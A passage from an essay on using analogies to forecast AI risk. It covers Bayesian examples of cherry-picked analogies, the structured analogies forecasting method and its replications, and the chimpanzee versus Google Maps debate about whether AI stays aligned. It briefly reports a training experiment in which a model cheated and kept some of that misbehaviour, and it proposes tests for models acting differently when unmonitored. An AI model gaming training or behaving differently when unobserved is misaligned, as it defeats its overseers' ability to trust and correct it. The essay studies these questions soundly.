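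The method does not show which factors matter when the sources differ in several ways. The earlier rulings gave the judges in 1941 a reason to care about inspection. People who compare AI with animals or empires have no such rulings to consult. If they disagree about what caused the outcome in the source, they need more cases.

### Why the search matters

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use the episode to illustrate their suspicion that people stop looking for analogies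 once they find one that supports their forecast.

Bayes's theorem shows how much it matters that people search for all the relevant cases, as Barnett asks. Suppose a listener gives some claim about AI a probability of 10%. An advocate of the claim goes looking for a supporting analogy, and would find one with probability 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.90 if it were false, since there are so many things to compare AI with. When the advocate produces an analogy, the listener's probability becomes

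0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905,

or about 10.5%. Now suppose that both sides agree on a test in advance, and that the result the claim predicts has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate found a supporting analogy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% |
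| The advocate searched and found none | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.3% |
| The agreed test came out as the claim predicts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| The agreed test came out the other way | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7% |

The advocate would need 26 such analogies to shift the listener's belief as much as one successful test would, even if each were independent of the others. The second row shows that an advocate's failure to find any analogy would be stronger evidence than finding one, but advocates seldom report such a failure.

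An analogy can be stronger evidence for a claim when it was chosen at random than when an advocate picked it because it fits. Suppose there are 30 possible comparisons, and each independently has a 20% chance of fitting the claim if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A listener who thinks the claim is 10% likely should raise that to about 18% if a comparison drawn at random fits. An advocate who can try all 30 will almost certainly find at least one that fits (99.9% if the claim is true, 96% if it is false), so hearing about one such fit should raise the listener's probability only to 10.4%. If the advocate instead reports all 30 results, the probability should rise to about 30% if six fit and fall to about 4% if only three do.

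These figures are invented and treat the comparisons as independent, but they show why it is useful to ask a speaker who offers an analogy how many others they considered. To make a better list of cases, someone first writes down a rule for what counts as a case. Then someone, preferably a different person, collects the cases before anyone looks up how they ended. One such list would be the small expeditions of conquest between 1492 and 1600.

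### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong turned this advice into a forecasting procedure. It divides the work between experts, who know about past cases, and an administrator, who does the reasoning:

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, with help from unbiased people or from people with opposite biases.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably five or more.
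3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert notes the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and says which possible outcome of the present situation its outcome matches.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. In the study, this was the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

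They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and excluded answers from experts who recognised the case. Each conflict came with a list of three to six possible outcomes. Other experts received the same material and predicted the outcome without using the procedure. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
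|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Players demanding 55% of a sport's revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee whose job had been downgraded | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding on new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries in dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
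| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did hardly better than chance. Experts who thought of at least two analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of one. When they also had direct experience of the closest analogy, 60% of their forecasts were right, though there were only 23 such forecasts. Long experience as a conflict specialist did not help. In 22 cases, experts made predictions that their own analogies did not imply. They were right 25% of the time, while the administrator's rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45% of the time.

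The researchers did not randomly assign experts to the two methods, and someone who can list several analogies from personal experience may know more about that sort of conflict. Experts who tried the analogy method but thought of none went into the unaided group. They scored 34%, so moving them there does not explain the gap.

Later tests found smaller gains. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country, such as the share of eligible students who would buy a subsidised laptop. Twenty experts used a looser version of the method, in which they made the final forecast themselves. Across five questions, their average error was 8.4% lower than that of the 20 experts who did not use analogies, but they did worse on two of the questions.

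Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave MBA students a disguised description of a space mission and asked what share of its five objectives it would achieve. Guessing among the five possible answers would be right 20% of the time. The students were right 22.6% of the time unaided and 27.3% with analogies. The difference is very small, and the same students had already tried the question once before using analogies. Everybody got the other two questions right, so those questions could not show which method was better.

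In both of these later studies, people who discussed their analogies in a group did much better. A single group of five experts cut the average error on the government schemes by 54%, and 57% of the student groups chose the right answer about the space mission. But Green and Armstrong had found no gain from collaboration, and there were at most eight student groups, so it is too early to conclude that discussion caused the improvement.

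This method may be harder to apply to superintelligence. Strikes and takeovers are common, and many of the experts had been through similar ones, but nobody has been through a conflict with something more capable than people. Those who cite Cortés know him from books, and in the original study, forecasts based on second-hand accounts were right 37% of the time, compared with 49% for those based on the experience of the experts or people close to them. The method also relies on a rating of overall similarity, which Walliser and colleagues consider meaningless. It presumably works because the experts rate similarity with a particular question in mind. The parts most worth borrowing are the order of the steps and the fixed rule, which make it harder to drop an analogy after seeing its conclusion.

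### Combining several classes

A forecaster can use several reference classes instead of choosing one. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed weighting several classes and models, combining their forecasts, and then adjusting the result for what is special about the case.

He took the idea of combination from machine learning, where programs often merge the predictions of several models. One standard method weights each model by how likely it is to be the true one. Kristine Monteith and colleagues explained in 2011 why this often does badly. The method allows for uncertainty about which model is correct, but assumes that exactly one of them is. If none is, it settles on the single model closest to the truth, although a blend would be closer. Monteith's team got better results by weighing blends against each other. The same reasoning applies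 well to analogies, because nobody thinks that AI literally is a chimpanzee or a piece of mapping software. It may resemble the first in one respect and the second in another.

Computer chips show why adjustment is necessary and how people can fail to make it. Clock speeds rose steadily for decades, then almost stopped rising around 2004, mainly because smaller transistors leak more current. Engineers knew about this problem. A 1974 paper had described one such leak, and the industry's 2001 roadmap included a warning that chips could hit a "Red Brick Wall" as early as 2003. Yet the roadmap's figures for future clock speeds did not account for the leakage and stayed far too high until the 2007 edition. Its publishers described the figures as targets, not predictions.

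The usual objection is that the weights come from intuition. Suppose three reference classes suggest that a powerful AI system would seriously depart from its developers' intentions with probabilities of 30%, 10% and 1%. One forecaster gives them weights of 20%, 50% and 30% and gets about 11%. Another chooses 60%, 30% and 10% and gets about 21%. Kokotajlo has complained that people mix outside and inside views in this way, and denies that research on forecasting tournaments supports the practice. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all 210 of their experts' analogies. The combined forecasts were right 39–40% of the time, worse than using only the most similar analogy but better than unaided judgement.

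Combining rival analogies still lets others see and dispute the weights, and it shows whether the dispute matters. If 11% and 21% would justify the same precautions, the two forecasters don't have to agree on the weights.

### From an analogy to a prediction

A commenter on Barnett's essay proposed treating analogies as weak evidence that reference classes and models can override. The commenter would let people answer one analogy with another, but only briefly, before discussing how each resembles the case in question. Carroll and Sørensen (2024) make a similar suggestion about company strategy. They accept that many logicians consider analogy a weak kind of argument, and examine how managers can use it to develop better arguments.

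We judge an analogy by how well its source matches the target, but we judge a model by how well it accounts for facts about the target itself. To turn an analogy into a model, an advocate states which factors produce the outcome, without referring to ants, empires or any other source, and works out what those factors imply for something people can observe. Testing that implication is useful only if advocates of the rival analogies expect different results and say beforehand what would count against their views. People did this with the chess comparison by turning it into the claim that a stronger player can win from far behind, and games played by the chess engine Leela showed roughly how far.

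### The chimpanzee and Google Maps

In the interview that produced the chimpanzee comparison, Wiblin said that a young chimpanzee may seem to be learning that people can be trusted, but it has a different kind of mind and may be drawing other conclusions. He suggested that people who are untroubled by AI are thinking of something like Google Maps, which people designed for a purpose and which has never started to act bizarrely. Barnett objects that informed optimists don't think this way, but many other people do.

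The two comparisons are rivals only if they answer the same question. If Cotra means just that a well-raised system could turn out badly, a defender of the Google Maps view can agree. The comparisons conflict on whether an AI system is likely to keep to its developers' intentions as it becomes more capable.

The next step is to set out the factors that might make Google Maps reliable and chimpanzees dangerous.

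| Factor | Google Maps | Home-raised chimpanzee | Present AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where its behaviour comes from | largely rules that engineers wrote | inheritance, then upbringing | training |
| Whether its makers or owners can trace why it acts | mostly | no | for some actions |
| Whether they can select and alter versions | yes | no | yes |
| Whether it acts on its own over long periods | no | yes | increasingly, on tasks that people set |
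| Whether it becomes more powerful | little | yes, as it grows up | yes, from one version to the next |
| Whether it has aims that nobody gave it | no | yes | disputed |

The first row settles part of the dispute because it contains the difference that Cotra pointed out. This is a critical disanalogy, since the engineers' control was the reason for trusting Google Maps. But a defender can repair the argument by pointing out that Google Maps also uses machine learning, to predict traffic, and has not acquired any aims of its own. Training alone is therefore not enough to make a tool behave like an animal. The important factor may be training on long, varied tasks that reward planning, and Google Maps provides no evidence about that.

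The chimpanzee argument also has a gap. A chimpanzee is dangerous because of what it inherited from wild ancestors, and an AI system has no such ancestors. The closest equivalent is whatever earlier training has left in the system. Anthropic's experiment on cheating gives the analogy some support, because safety training removed only part of the model's earlier misbehaviour. But the researchers could mostly prevent the problem by changing what they told the model during training, and chimpanzee owners have no comparable remedy.

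Listing cases is of limited help. A fair list for the tool side would include all widely used software that learned its behaviour from data, with a record of anything it did that its makers would have forbidden. Wiblin mentioned recommendation algorithms as another source for the reassuring view, but people have accused these of promoting content that their makers never meant to favour, so they might not support it. A fair list for the other side would include every species that people commonly raise by hand. That includes the golden retriever, which reopens the argument over whether to count domesticated animals. Neither list contains anything that became better at reasoning than the people who made or raised it.

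The two views predict different behaviour in current systems. If unwanted behaviour is an ordinary defect, as in a tool, it should appear about as often whether or not there are signs of monitoring, and a repair should hold in new settings. If the system is more like the chimpanzee, unwanted behaviour should be concentrated where supervision is weak or where the system has new abilities, and repairs should fail there. Researchers can give successive models the same tasks with and without signs of monitoring, and decide in advance how large a difference would count for either side. A difference that grew as the models became more capable would be a reason to worry about later ones, while one that shrank would support the tool view.

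Even with these tests, people would still have to judge whether a trend that holds below human ability continues above it, and how much weight to give a lapse that researchers set out to provoke. The two sides also disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Barnett asked why reasonably good training would not produce aligned systems, while Cotra's listeners may want a reason to think that it would. People who agree on a probability can still disagree about how small it must be before going ahead.

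### Keeping several analogies, and disputes that no fact settles

If no procedure picks out one best analogy, it may be better to keep several. A single analogy can narrow what people look for. The physicists who compared hydrogen with a tuning fork, for example, kept looking for musical patterns in its light for many years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worse possibility, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched because people construct data that fit it. Someone who uses both the chimpanzee and Google Maps analogies has a reason to ask whether a system has aims and, if so, how it acquired them.

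One reply to Barnett recommended always giving analogies in pairs. The speaker offers one, names a plausible alternative, and explains why the first is better or where AI falls between the two. Cotra has also compared AI to a corporation, which consists of people but often pursues something other than an average of what those people want. This comparison suggests that a system of many well-behaved parts could behave badly, a possibility that the chimpanzee and Google Maps analogies don't raise.

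Having several analogies also makes it easier to switch whenever one becomes inconvenient. A speaker can avoid this by saying in advance which analogy applies to which question.

Some of these disputes have no answer, as a sceptic may point out. If we knew everything in the last column of the table about a particular system, we would learn nothing more by asking whether it was really more like a tool or more like an animal. People can drop disputes like this.

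Lawmakers may have to choose between analogies, because they sometimes have to treat a new thing as if it were one of the old ones. Under the ginger beer ruling, a manufacturer had to take reasonable care, whereas English law makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful. A legislature that chose between these rules for AI developers would be deciding who should pay for accidents, not discovering what AI is, and could defend its choice by its effects. Following precedent is also justified on practical grounds, because it lets people predict what courts will do while leaving room for the law to change.

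Whether a superintelligence would turn against its makers is a factual question, although nobody can look up the answer beforehand, and the evidence that would settle it might come too late to use. People who treat it as a matter of taste, like choosing between two labels, have no reason to run the tests that could narrow down the answer.
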